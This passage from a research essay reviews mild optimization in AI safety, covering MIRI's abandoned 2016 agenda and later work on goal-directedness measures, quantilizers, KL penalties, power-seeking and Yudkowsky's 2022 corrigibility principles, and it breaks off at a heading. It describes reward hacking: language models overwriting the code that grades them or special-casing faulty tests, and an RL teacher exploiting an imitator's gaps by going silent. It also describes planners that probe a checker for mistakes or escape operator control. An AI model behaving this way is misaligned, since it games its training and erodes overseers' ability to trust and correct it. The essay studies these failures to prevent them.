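MIRI initially hired for the project. A 2016 MIRI newsletter, which the Future of Life Institute republished, announced that Ryan Carey was joining the machine learning team as an assistant research fellow. Taylor led the work, but by June 2017 she was no longer working on the agenda's problems. She explained why in a personal statement, which MIRI's *June 2017 Newsletter* listed among the month's research updates (Bensinger, 2017).

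Progress had been slow. Taylor and Carey had developed some concrete ideas about identifying ambiguity, but Taylor now thought this was probably a dead end. Work on many of the other problems had led to a slightly better understanding, but that understanding was still vague and had not brought a solution closer.

Taylor thought the main reason was that the problems were very hard. She and her colleagues had mostly chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, without a strong intuition that progress was possible. Each problem involved an existing method with a known flaw and a vague reason to expect that something better existed, such as humans doing it differently. It was also unclear what would count as a solution, so the problems did not suit the purely theoretical work she preferred.

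Her description fits mild optimization well, although her statement does not discuss it separately. Satisficing was the flawed method, and people's ability to stop when a job is good enough gave reason to hope for a better one. Without a measure of optimization, researchers had no clear way to show that a design was mild.

Taylor also acknowledged that she had mostly done other things while officially in charge of the agenda. She had worked on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims, and had tried to understand why Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed. She thought this was mostly the right decision, though it had made the official story somewhat misleading. By then she expected that formalizing current ideas about the central safety problems would fail because the ideas were confused. She still recommended the agenda to newcomers as a list of problems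 to think about.

MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* announced that Taylor and LaVictoire had left and that Marcello Herreshoff, Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski had joined as full-time researchers. MIRI said its research priorities had "shifted somewhat" to reflect these staff changes. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later agreed with an outsider's impression that MIRI had never done much work on the agenda because the key researchers left. He added that the remaining researchers still looked at the agenda's problems periodically, but mostly did not find them tractable enough to focus on heavily.

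MIRI's staff therefore gave two reasons for the end of the project, the departures and the difficulty of the problems. How much each mattered can only be inferred. Taylor had stopped working on the problems while she was still at MIRI, which suggests that the project was already in trouble. Her statement does not explain why she left, so it would be a guess to say that she left because of the lack of progress.

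*MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* still included most of the topics, placing them under "robust delegation", the problem of handing a task to another agent, such as an AI system or a successor, and being able to trust it.

### New research directions and the move to policy

*2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (Soares, November 2018) described a further programme that MIRI was pursuing alongside its theoretical work. The researchers wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the method by which neural networks learn from their errors. They sought new foundations for optimization that would be transparent and easier to align from the start. They wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in the programming language Haskell, and kept the technical details private.

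Soares thought that even if current systems became much more robust, an AGI built on similar principles would be too opaque to align in practice. This seems to contradict the 2016 agenda, which assumed that advanced AI would resemble existing machine learning. But Bensinger understood the agenda to assume that researchers would still need deep new insights to align such systems, so MIRI's change of course may have been smaller than it looks.

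Some people at MIRI hoped the new programme would eventually help with every basic requirement for AI that carries out limited tasks. Yudkowsky's list of those requirements included mild optimization. Soares also reported that he had solved the original version of the tiling agents problem, the question of how an agent can trust successors that reason as it does, but he left the details for a later paper. Those details might have mattered for mild optimization, because an AI would have to pass its mildness on to its successors.

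The agenda's difficulty with measuring optimization remained. Soares wrote that if pressed to explain what he meant by "optimization", he would have to be careful to "avoid spouting nonsense". He took this as a sign that he was still confused about the concept.

MIRI later reduced its technical research overall. *MIRI's 2024 end of year update* describes "scaled-back alignment research ambitions" in 2021 and 2022, while the institute re-evaluated its strategy. In 2023 it turned to broad public communication, and *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team* confirmed that technical research was no longer the top priority, at least for the foreseeable future. In *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, the institute expected to prioritize policy and communications over research. One of MIRI's aims was to make an international agreement between major governments more likely.

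MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team in 2024. Demski, who had joined as Taylor was leaving, lost his job as a result (Demski, *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, August 2024). MIRI still did some alignment research, but much less than before. It also set up a Technical Governance Team. One of its members, Peter Barnett, joined MIRI in December 2022 to work on technical alignment and now studies the uses and limits of AI evaluations in regulation.

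These decisions affected nearly all of MIRI's technical work, so they are weak evidence about mild optimization in particular, which had dropped out of the institute's plans years earlier. A shortage of money does not explain MIRI's present priorities either. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported that its first fundraiser in six years had brought in $3.4 million. Two further gifts, of $10 million and $2.9 million, helped roughly triple its reserves.

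## What later research made of the agenda's four proposals

After MIRI set its 2016 agenda aside, researchers elsewhere did work relevant to all four directions Taylor and colleagues had suggested for mild optimization. Few of these researchers were trying to build a mild optimizer. Some wanted to know how to tell whether an AI has goals at all, and others wanted to stop language models from cheating in training. Nearly all the results concern an AI's present behavior, and few address whether it would stay mild while changing itself or building another AI.

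### Measuring how hard an AI optimizes

The agenda's proposal to penalize an AI for displaying high intelligence needs a way to measure intelligence or optimization. A later candidate is maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), introduced in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). MEG builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people are justified in attributing a goal to a system if doing so helps them predict its behaviour, and it measures how much the attribution improves their predictions.

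The main example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese either to its left or right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves toward it 80% of the time. To calculate the mouse's MEG, an observer first picks a goal it might have, such as a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

The observer then works out how a mouse with that goal would behave. A real mouse may be bad at getting cheese, so MEG allows for every level of competence, and for each level it assumes the most random behaviour that achieves it. In a single choice, this gives action a the probability

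P(a) = exp(β × u(a)) / Σ exp(β × u(b)).

Here u(a) is the expected utility of a, and the sum runs over every available action b. β represents competence. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it chooses the better direction more reliably. Setting β = ln 2, or about 0.69, predicts this mouse's behavior best and gives an 80% chance of moving toward the cheese.

Finally, the observer compares this prediction with a guess that treats both directions as equally likely. The average logarithm of the probability assigned to the mouse's actual moves is −0.50 for the prediction and −0.69 for the guess. MEG is the difference, 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues calculate the scores for 80% and 100%. The other rows follow from the same formula.

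| How often the mouse moves toward the cheese | Best-fitting β | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 0.69 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 95% | 1.47 | 0.49 |
| 100% | ∞ | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because neither result is likely to be an accident. Doubling all the utilities leaves the score unchanged. The score is zero for any goal the system cannot affect, and the maximum score rises with the number of decisions and the number of options in each.

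MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent has to reach a corner while wind pushes it toward a cliff. When they made the agent act at random more often, its MEG fell toward zero. They then made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four, and measured the best policy for each version. MEG for the actual goal fell, because doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to do it.

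However, when the algorithm could search for whichever goal best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so reaching those squares looked like its only goal. An easy task did not make the agent look less goal-directed overall, which fits the argument that giving an agent a limited order does not make it a mild optimizer.

MEG would make a poor penalty, and MacDermott and colleagues do not propose it as one. Their algorithm adjusts β until the predicted expected score matches the real one, and nothing else about the behaviour affects the result. Suppose one AI hires a painter and another releases machines that copy themselves, and each has a 0.97 chance of producing a pink car. Both have the same MEG for the goal of a pink car. Penalizing MEG would therefore reduce the AI's success without making its methods milder.

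Testing for a wider class of goals could tell the two AIs apart, but only if someone had thought to include the number of machines. If a system pursues something that nobody measures, its MEG may be misleadingly low. But any system that behaves predictably has the maximum MEG for the goal of performing its own actions, so measuring a language model against the text it writes would reveal little. Designers would have to know which variables matter, as they do with impact measures.

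Calculating MEG requires running various policies in the environment, which is unwise if one of them might be catastrophic. It may also take too much computation in large environments. Two nearly identical policies can score very differently if their first moves differ and they then face different situations.

MEG does not solve the problem of delegation either. For a single choice among ten actions, it can be at most ln 10, or about 2.3, even if one of the actions is to start a powerful maximizer. The maximizer's own decisions would count only if someone measured them separately. One theorem shows that an agent that can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow must look at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow's state as toward next week's. This would help with monitoring, because an observer would not always have to wait for the distant result. But the theorem concerns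 what an agent is doing now, and gives it no reason to stay mild.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It finds conceptual and technical problems in MacDermott and colleagues' definition, and argues that looking for goals inside a model has problems of its own. Designers could still penalize goal-directedness by choosing a standard and applying it consistently, but a capable AI would then have a reason to look for whatever the standard had missed.

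### Games and tests with loopholes

The agenda also suggested building games with glitches, to find designs that score well without exploiting the glitches. Carey did something close to this in 2019. He changed the rewards in two standard test environments. In a third, he kept the original score but assumed the designer disapproved of a known trick for raising it.

| Environment | What the AI gets rewards for | What the designer wants | What the maximizer did |
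|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Being as far to the right as possible | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | Leaning forward | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | The score in the game | A high score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers and nudged the table to keep it there |

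Carey made his quantilizers from recordings of people playing games. He ranked the recordings by the flawed reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate those. Because he ranked whole games rather than single moves, the permitted departure from human play did not compound with each move.

The quantilizers did better than the maximizer in all three environments by the designer's standard, although the theory did not guarantee this. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation, which copied all the recordings, but those with larger q did not improve on imitation substantially. In the other two environments, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. So the claim in Carey's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines is too strong. His account of the method also gives the range of q as 0.125 to 0.5, which leaves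 out the 0.01 that produced his best result.

The quantilizers did best in Hopper, even though Taylor's guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, where the designer's unstated preference could only lower the score. Sample size may explain part of this. The top 1% of the 3,835 Hopper recordings is about 38 games, while the top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is fewer than four, which is very little for a network to learn from.

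Plain imitation performed well, which suggests that much of the protection came from the human players, who mostly played as the designer intended. The agents also had no way to build another agent, so the experiments did not test whether a quantilizer would remain a quantilizer.

Language models now provide more realistic examples of the same problem. Developers usually train models to write code by rewarding them for passing tests, and the tests may be wrong. According to *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming without Modifying the Specification*, models can learn from flawed rewards to write code that treats an incorrect test as a special case. They can also learn to overwrite the function that evaluates them instead of writing correct code, or to put an evaluation metric ahead of the quality of a chat response.

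The remedy changes the prompts but not the faulty reward. Developers first ask for answers with a prompt that discourages the misbehaviour, then train the model on those answers as though the prompt had permitted it. This makes the model less likely to learn to cheat, presumably because it sees examples of honest work even where cheating is allowed.

A method that works without a corrected reward is useful, since developers often don't know how a reward is wrong. But someone still has to describe the misbehaviour well enough to discourage it in a prompt. A mild optimizer would be less likely to find a loophole that nobody thought to mention. The method also does not address whether the changes it makes to a model's current behaviour would carry over to a system that the model builds.

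### Language models with a target to keep to

More points are always better in a game, so a game score can't show whether an AI will stop once it has enough. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models simple tasks in which more is not always better. In some, the model had to keep one or more quantities near a target, as an animal keeps its body temperature steady. In another, it had to use a renewable resource without exhausting it.

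Another task had two goals, each with no upper limit but with diminishing returns. For example, if the value of each good is the square root of its amount, nine units of each are worth 3 + 3 = 6, while eighteen units of one and none of the other are worth about 4.2. A sensible agent would therefore balance the two.

In the first version of the study, Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini in ten trials of 100 steps for each task. The models clearly understood the goals and often behaved well for many steps before drifting. In some trials they ignored the target and kept increasing the quantity. In others they stopped balancing several goals and maximized one, or fell into repeating patterns, seeming to copy their own earlier moves.

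Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the models were not merely confused, because confusion alone would not make the failures resemble a runaway maximizer so consistently. The copying suggests a less alarming explanation for some cases, since a model that raises a quantity mainly because it did so on the previous step would look like a maximizer without having any goal. The study doesn't report overall failure rates, and both models are small and old by 2026 standards, so it can't show how common the problem is in current systems.

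It does show that an AI's behaviour may not stay bounded over a long task, even if its goal is bounded, clearly stated and understood. This drift differs from the lack of reflective stability that worried Yudkowsky, in which a satisficer builds a maximizer because its rule permits it to. These models departed from their instructions without deciding to change themselves.

### A penalty for departing from a base model

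Taylor's quantilizer needs a base distribution of fairly safe actions, and the agenda called for ways to extend the quantilizer to tasks where designers can't easily specify such a distribution. Developers of language models use a related method on a large scale. They first train a model to predict text, much of it written by people, and then use reinforcement learning to make it produce outputs with a higher reward. They add a penalty for departing from the original model so that the second stage doesn't change it too much.

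The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If π₀(y) is the probability that the base model gives to an output y, and π(y) is the probability that the new model gives to it, then

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

Training then aims to maximize the expected reward minus λ times this penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution. At the best compromise, moving a little probability from one output to another must bring no gain, so R(y) − λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) has to be the same for every output, where R(y) is the reward. It follows that

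π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(R(y)/λ).

The new model therefore multiplies each of the base model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. A quantilizer caps that factor at 1/q, but the KL penalty does not cap it. The difference is large in the stock market example, where a crash has a base probability of one in a million and an expected gain of 1,000.

| Method | Probability of crashing the market |
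|---|---|
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| KL penalty with λ = 200 | 0.00015 |
| KL penalty with λ = 100 | 0.02 |
| KL penalty with λ = 50 | 0.998 |

Halving λ from 100 to 50 turns a small risk into near certainty. A strict limit on the total divergence is more predictable than a penalty, but still weaker than quantilizing. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 never has a KL divergence above ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Another AI that kept to the same limit could crash the market up to 38% of the time. The divergence from making a rare action more likely grows only with the logarithm of the increase, so a clever AI can use nearly all of its allowed divergence on one drastic action.

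KL divergence does offer a rough way to measure optimization. Cohen and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used it this way. They trained models on a simple reward that stood in for a "real" one, and tracked both as the models moved away from the base model. The real reward eventually began to fall, much as the total of happiness and beauty does in Neth's example. This measure requires a suitable base model, but it lets developers see how far they have pushed a system.

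### Why a learned imitator may not be a safe base

Cohen and colleagues found a deeper problem with keeping an AI's behavior close to that of people its designers trust. The designers can usually supply only a model that imitates those people. Training makes the model assign a reasonable probability to whatever those people actually do, but does not ensure that it assigns no probability to what they would never do.

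Suppose a trusted person never sends a threatening message and an imitator sends one 0.5% of the time. The imitator is a close match, because the person's divergence from it is only about 0.005. An AI that copies the imitator exactly has no divergence from it, but its divergence from the person is infinite, because it sometimes does something the person never does. Divergences don't add up like distances, so an AI can stay close to the imitator without staying close to the person.

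The main theorem shows how an AI could exploit this gap. It concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any hypothesis that fits the data so far, another makes the same predictions until some event first occurs, and then predicts that the people will pursue the AI's reward as effectively as possible. No data collected before the event can distinguish between the two. If the extra instruction takes Δ bits to write, the ideal imitator gives the second hypothesis at least 2^−Δ times as much weight as the first.

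An AI can therefore wait for something new to happen and then switch to pursuing its reward, even though the people it imitates would never behave this way. The switch adds a limited amount of divergence once, no matter how long the AI continues afterwards. The added divergence is small if the reward and the event are both simple to describe. "Maximize the sum of rewards" is very simple, and the AI may have many events to choose from.

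More training data helps surprisingly little. As the data covers more of the simple events, the simplest event that hasn't yet happened becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues proved that this complexity grows extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous amounts of data.

They then looked for signs of the effect in the language model Mixtral. In a written conversation, the AI played a teacher and Mixtral played the student. The teacher's reward depended on another program's score for how positive the student's replies were. Unmodified Mixtral was also the base model, and the teacher could depart from it by a total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

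With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program scored an empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more empty replies. It used most of its allowance at the start, because Mixtral itself predicted more silence once the conversation was silent. With 10 nats, the teacher moved toward the same strategy with moderate success.

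Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared transcripts and chose the unmodified teacher over the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time, and over the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time. Ten nats corresponds to making a behaviour about 22,000 times as likely. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who repeatedly ignored a student. If they are right, the AI moved more than 10 nats away from human behaviour while staying within 10 nats of the imitator.

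In longer conversations with the same total allowance, silence was about as frequent with an allowance of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the average departure per word was lower. Developers who look only at that average could miss such a change. The usual method, a fixed penalty for each piece of text, worked even less well in this experiment, because the AI ignored the penalty once it found a strategy with a high enough reward.

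The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence was simple, but not because it earned a high reward, so the result does not confirm that strategies with nearly maximal reward tend to be simple. The theorem also concerns an ideal imitator that nobody can build. It is still a serious warning for quantilizers, because they too could start from a learned base distribution. If a strategy has a 1 in 22,000 chance under that distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would use it at most 1 time in 220, but one with q = 1/22,000 could use it every time.

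Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one, which keeps every hypothesis about people that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three plausible hypotheses put the chance of an action at 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the pessimistic imitator gives it 0. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the AI asks a person for help.

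With high probability, an AI that stays within a given divergence of this imitator is also at least that close to the trusted people. If they would never do something, the AI never does it either. This bears on reflective stability because trusted people might never release an unrestrained maximizer. The AI would then be unable to take the first step toward building one, even though it would have no preference for staying mild. This works only if the people never take that step, even by accident.

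The drawback is that the AI sometimes can't act without help. Its requests for help should become rarer over time, but nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator or approximate it reliably. Cohen and colleagues considered taking the lowest probability among several models, but were reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe was possible. They also expected any method of this kind to limit how far an AI could surpass people, and hoped for "decently-superhuman" performance rather than the best possible.

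### Why non-maximizers may also keep their options open

The agenda's remaining proposal was to remove an AI's incentives to modify itself or acquire more computing power, so that it would stay as weak as its designers made it. Alexander Turner, whose impact measure Armstrong had criticized, studied where such incentives come from. In 2021, he and others showed that most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the result does not depend on maximizing.

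They illustrate the argument with the video game *Pac-Man*. Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose his utilities for the ghost, the cherry and the apple are 10, 5 and 0. A maximizer goes left. But if the ghost's utility is swapped with the cherry's or the apple's, the maximizer goes right. Every set of utilities that favours death has two rearrangements that favour survival, because there are two ways to survive and one way to die.

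Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable if rearranging its inputs changes its choices in this way. If each input that leads to one set of outcomes has n rearrangements that lead to another set, with no overlap among the rearrangements, then at least n times as many inputs favour the second set as the first. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the argument to any decision rule that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes, including a satisficer that picks at random among acceptable outcomes and a quantilizer whose base distribution treats all outcomes alike.

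The table applies several rules to the six ways of assigning the utilities 10, 5 and 0.

| Decision rule | Death more likely | Equal chances | Survival more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Satisfice, accepting any utility of at least 5 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Quantilize with equal base probabilities and q = 2/3 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Choose at random | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Quantilize with a base probability of 0.98 for death and q = 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

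In the last row, the two fruits have a base probability of only 0.01 each. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 can at most double those probabilities, so Pac-Man dies at least 96% of the time whatever the utilities are. In the same way, an AI whose base distribution comes from people who nearly always accept an order to stop would also nearly always accept it. A good base distribution can therefore prevent the tendency, so the theorem's conclusion doesn't apply to every quantilizer.

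The theorem is also narrower than its title suggests. It counts rearrangements of goals and treats them all alike, while designers choose goals deliberately. It assumes that gaining power gives access to more outcomes, which is plausible for real AI systems but depends on the situation. Even the random rule tends to keep options open, although an agent following it isn't trying to preserve anything. The result shows that satisficing doesn't remove this tendency, but not that a satisficer would work hard to gain power.

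Turner and Tadepalli speculated that more capable training methods would be easier to aim at different goals, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power. Turner also doubted that training on a reward necessarily produces an agent that tries to maximize it. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem is about an agent's choices among outcomes and does not mention self-modification, but the same counting argument would apply to an AI's choice to modify itself if doing so let it achieve more things. This suggests that the incentives that the agenda's last proposal addresses will be hard to remove.

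### Agents that aim for a target range

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) designed an agent that doesn't maximize at all. The agent tracks several quantities, and its user gives it a set of acceptable expected totals, called an aspiration. In their example, the agent has to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of oranges and apples, for at most €1 each. If o and a are the numbers of oranges and apples and c is the total cost in euros, the aspiration is every combination with o, a ≥ 0 and c ≤ o + a = 10. The agent has no reason to buy an eleventh piece or to find the lowest possible price.

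Before acting, the agent calculates which totals it can reach from each situation. The exact set can have a complicated shape, so the agent works out the results of a few reference policies and uses only the totals that lie between those results. It needs d + 1 reference policies for d quantities, so a single quantity requires two, and the reachable totals then form a range.

The agent then has to keep its aspiration achievable whatever happens. Suppose its aspiration is an expected total of 10 apples, and good and bad market days are equally likely. On a good day it can end up with anything from 8 to 20 apples, and on a bad day with anything from 0 to 12. Averaging the two ranges gives 4 to 16, and 10 is halfway along that range. The agent therefore aims for the halfway point on either kind of day, 14 apples on a good day and 6 on a bad one, which keeps the expected total at 10.

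An agent of this type cares only about the expected total and doesn't try to make up for bad luck. Unlike the AI in Armstrong's widget factory, it therefore has no reason to control its suppliers to make the result more predictable.

An agent can behave in extreme ways even when its expected total is moderate. For example, a 1% chance of getting 1,000 apples, and otherwise none, has an expected total of 10. Dima and colleagues therefore add separate safety criteria. At each step, the agent picks one candidate action by any method its designers like, including one that favours cautious actions. It picks further candidates whose results would move the expected total in different directions. It then chooses among all the candidates at random, with probabilities that keep the expected total within the aspiration while giving the first candidate as much weight as possible. This lets designers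 add caution without losing the guarantee on the expected total.

The guarantee is strong, but it holds only in a finite environment where the agent never returns to an earlier situation and already knows the probability of every result. Planning time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions, which is manageable in a small simulation but not in a cancer laboratory, where the agent would have to list every situation that could arise. The safety criteria are rules of thumb with no comparable guarantee. Designers also have to choose which quantities to track, and the agent may ignore anything they leave out.

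Unlike a satisficer, an agent with this design has some protection against building a maximizer. A machine that collected a million apples would push the expected total far above 10, so the agent could start it only with a very small probability. The agent could still build a machine that worked extremely hard to deliver an average of exactly 10. Dima and colleagues don't analyse whether the agent would keep its decision procedure. Armstrong had expected agents that aim for a range of expected utility to rewrite themselves quickly. If the agent could choose to rewrite itself, the algorithm would evaluate that action like any other, by its expected totals and any safety criteria the designers had added.

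## The 2022 lists of corrigibility principles

Yudkowsky returned to mild optimization in June 2022, several years after MIRI had dropped it from its plans. He had just published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which gives reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, and the top-rated comment claimed that many other people could have written a similar list. Yudkowsky doubted that testing this claim would persuade anyone, and said he might fail a test himself if somebody else built it around what they found easy. People asked for a test anyway, so he set one in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, inviting LessWrong readers to write principles for a "Bounded Thing" that would carry out one task, or one kind of task, without destroying the world. They had about a day before he published his own list, which was about 2,200 words long and took him an afternoon.

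### A list inside a novel

The "tag" in the title is a term from glowfic, a kind of online fiction whose writers take turns posting replies. Yudkowsky was co-writing a glowfic novel about a man from dath ilan, an invented world, who lands in a Dungeons & Dragons country run by Hell. Dath ilan has a project called the Basement of the World, whose researchers have worked out how they would build a limited AI, so that the theory is ready if an emergency ever forces them to build one quickly. They think it would be unwise to build one just in case, because anyone who builds a bomb should expect that it might explode.

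Readers had good reasons to treat the list as a technical statement. Yudkowsky had announced it as a set of principles for AGI and said he had already written up some of them more seriously. Several match his Arbital topics, including mild optimization, low impact and conservatism. The arguments also don't depend on the plot. A reader later reposted the list on LessWrong as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, with its headings linked to the site's pages on the same subjects. One commenter asked the poster to name Yudkowsky as the author and to copy the post to the Alignment Forum, a site for more technical work.

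The fictional setting limits what the list can show. Dath ilan's researchers can easily define an AI that lets people press its off switch without trying to make them press it, and they have moved on to AIs that put off switches into everything they build. Soares had said a few years earlier that nobody knew how to do even the easier part. Yudkowsky's sixteen principles therefore describe what a limited AI should be like, and mostly leave out how to make one.

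### No part may look for the best

Yudkowsky's short version of the mild optimization principle is "No part of the Thing shall ever look for best solutions, only adequate ones." The longer version adds that the AI stops looking once it has an adequate solution. It also forbids the AI to look for the best solution even if that solution is limited in space and time and the search takes limited effort.

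The one exception is for small formal spaces that the programmers know when they compile the program. Suppose a robot has to tighten five bolts and the distances between them are fixed. There are only 120 possible orders, so the programmers could check every one, and the shortest route can't shock them. The AI can safely look for the best order. It is not allowed to look for the best solution according to a model it has learned, such as a model of a factory or a human body, because that model will contain errors and a search for the highest score tends to find them.

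Some ordinary software is hard to classify by this distinction. A language model picks each word from a fixed list, but the scores it gives those words come from training. A program that always takes the highest-scoring word is therefore looking for the best solution under a learned model, usually without harm. Yudkowsky did not say how small a formal space has to be, or whether a fixed list of options is enough when the scores are learned.

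He justifies the rule by arguing that a hard search ends up in an extreme corner of the space of solutions. Other qualities that are correlated with the score then become extreme too, and extreme forces and conditions are more likely to break something. Suppose an AI is choosing a pump design, and the score measures how much water the pump moves but not the pressure in the pipes, which has a 0.5 correlation with the score. The table gives the average results, in standard deviations above a typical design, assuming both the score and the pressure are normally distributed.

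| How the AI chooses | Score | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0 |
| The first design it finds with a score of at least 1 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| The best of 1,000 designs | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| The best of a million designs | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| The best of a billion designs | 6.1 | 3.0 |

If the AI looks for the best design, the pressure rises as the AI gets better at searching, but if it takes the first adequate one, the pressure stays at 0.8 however many designs it could have considered. A real pump has many such qualities, including heat, noise and wear, and a hard search pushes all the correlated ones at once.

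The main change from the Arbital version is that Yudkowsky's 2022 definition limits optimization at every stage of an AI's thinking. Arbital defined mild optimization by what the whole agent does, and Yudkowsky had previously mentioned limiting every stage only as one of several possible remedies for edge instantiation. An AI that settles for a 99% chance of a pink car would now break the rule if it looked for the most persuasive way to ask the owner's permission.

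An exchange under the challenge shows why the inner steps matter. A reader who had listed engineering precautions compared a safe AI to a contractor. If a contractor can't meet the requirements in the usual way but finds a novel solution, people discuss it and agree to it first. Another reader replied that the comparison assumes the contractor's thinking is safe even if the plan isn't. An AI that is trying to make a good plan, and can reason about how to achieve its goals, may realize that escaping its operators' control would give it more books and computing power to plan with. It could try to escape before it had any plan to submit for approval. A rule about the final plan would therefore come too late, whereas Yudkowsky's rule would also require the AI to settle for adequate planning.

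The new version also drops the Arbital version's setting for how hard the AI may optimize, which nobody knew how to measure. Programmers can sometimes tell from the code whether a routine ranks all its options and returns the top one. But they face the measurement problem again when they choose a standard for "adequate", because a high enough standard is almost the same as asking for the best. The rule also covers only parts of the AI, and a second AI that it builds may not count as one, so mildness still has to be made to extend to any AI it builds.

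### Adequacy in the other principles

Taskishness comes before mild optimization on the list. It limits a task, and every subtask, in space, time, knowledge and effort. In programming terms, the AI has only "for" loops, which repeat a set number of times, and no "while" loops, which repeat as long as a condition holds and may never end. For example, it looks for ten members of a category instead of trying to list them all, and it thinks until it has found a strategy or five minutes have passed.

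Neither principle is enough alone. A fast AI could be taskish and still compare a billion plans in five minutes and choose the best, which would not be mild. An AI that accepts the first adequate plan is mild, but it could search forever if none exists, which would violate taskishness. An AI that follows both principles sometimes has to give up and report that it has failed.

Another principle is that utilities should run from 0 to 1 and that the AI's ordinary work should use most of that range. Using most of the range is as important as bounding it. Suppose success at a task is worth 0.501, failure is worth 0.500, and some fantastic outcome is worth 1. A 0.2% chance of the fantastic outcome would matter about as much as succeeding at the task. If success is worth 0.9 and failure 0.1, the same chance matters very little.

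Yudkowsky also set a probability floor of about one in a million. If something less likely than that still seems important enough to affect the plan, the AI should stop and report an error. With utilities between 0 and 1, such an event can change a plan's expected utility by at most a millionth. An AI that changes its plan over a difference that small is probably either calculating its utilities wrongly or optimizing much too hard, so the error report would also be a rough test of mildness.

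Under the low impact principle, the AI should look for a solution with few effects beyond those that almost any non-extreme solution would have. A similar exemption for typical consequences had been considered on Arbital. The 2022 wording depends on some idea of mildness, because it requires a way to tell which solutions are extreme. Yudkowsky also warned against telling the AI to reduce its impact as much as possible, since it might cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient dies. The AI should therefore look for an impact that is low enough, not the lowest possible. He admitted that low impact is much easier to name than to express mathematically, because the designers have to define it before they know what concepts the AI will learn.

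Yudkowsky would have a separate part of the system check for long-range effects, and would allow it somewhat more cognitive power than the part that makes plans. The checker answers only yes or no, and the planner must not use its answers to shape the solution. Suppose the checker misses 1% of dangerous plans. It will probably catch a single dangerous plan, but a planner that can keep submitting new ones will get one approved after about 100 attempts on average. The planner would then be searching for the checker's mistakes, even if its goal were only to find an adequate plan.

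Yudkowsky illustrated conservatism with a banana. If an ordinary banana will solve the problem, the AI should use one rather than genetically engineer a special one. More generally, it should choose a solution that is unsurprising under its own probability distribution, but not the least surprising one. To see the difference, suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The surprise of a sequence with probability p is −log₂ p bits, so each head adds 0.74 bits and each tail adds 1.32.

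The least surprising sequence is 100 heads in a row, at 74 bits. A sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has 97 bits, so each one is less likely than 100 heads, but people actually get results like this because there are vastly more such sequences. An AI that minimized surprise would choose a sequence that nobody would expect to see. Yudkowsky added that an unusual task should have a solution that is at least a little unusual.

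He made the same allowance when he asked for plans that can be described reasonably briefly, though not as briefly as possible, in the operators' own concepts. In each case, even a safety property becomes dangerous if the AI pursues it as far as it can. Conservatism affects which solutions the AI finds first, which mildness can't do alone because it only determines when the AI stops looking.

### Who decides what is adequate

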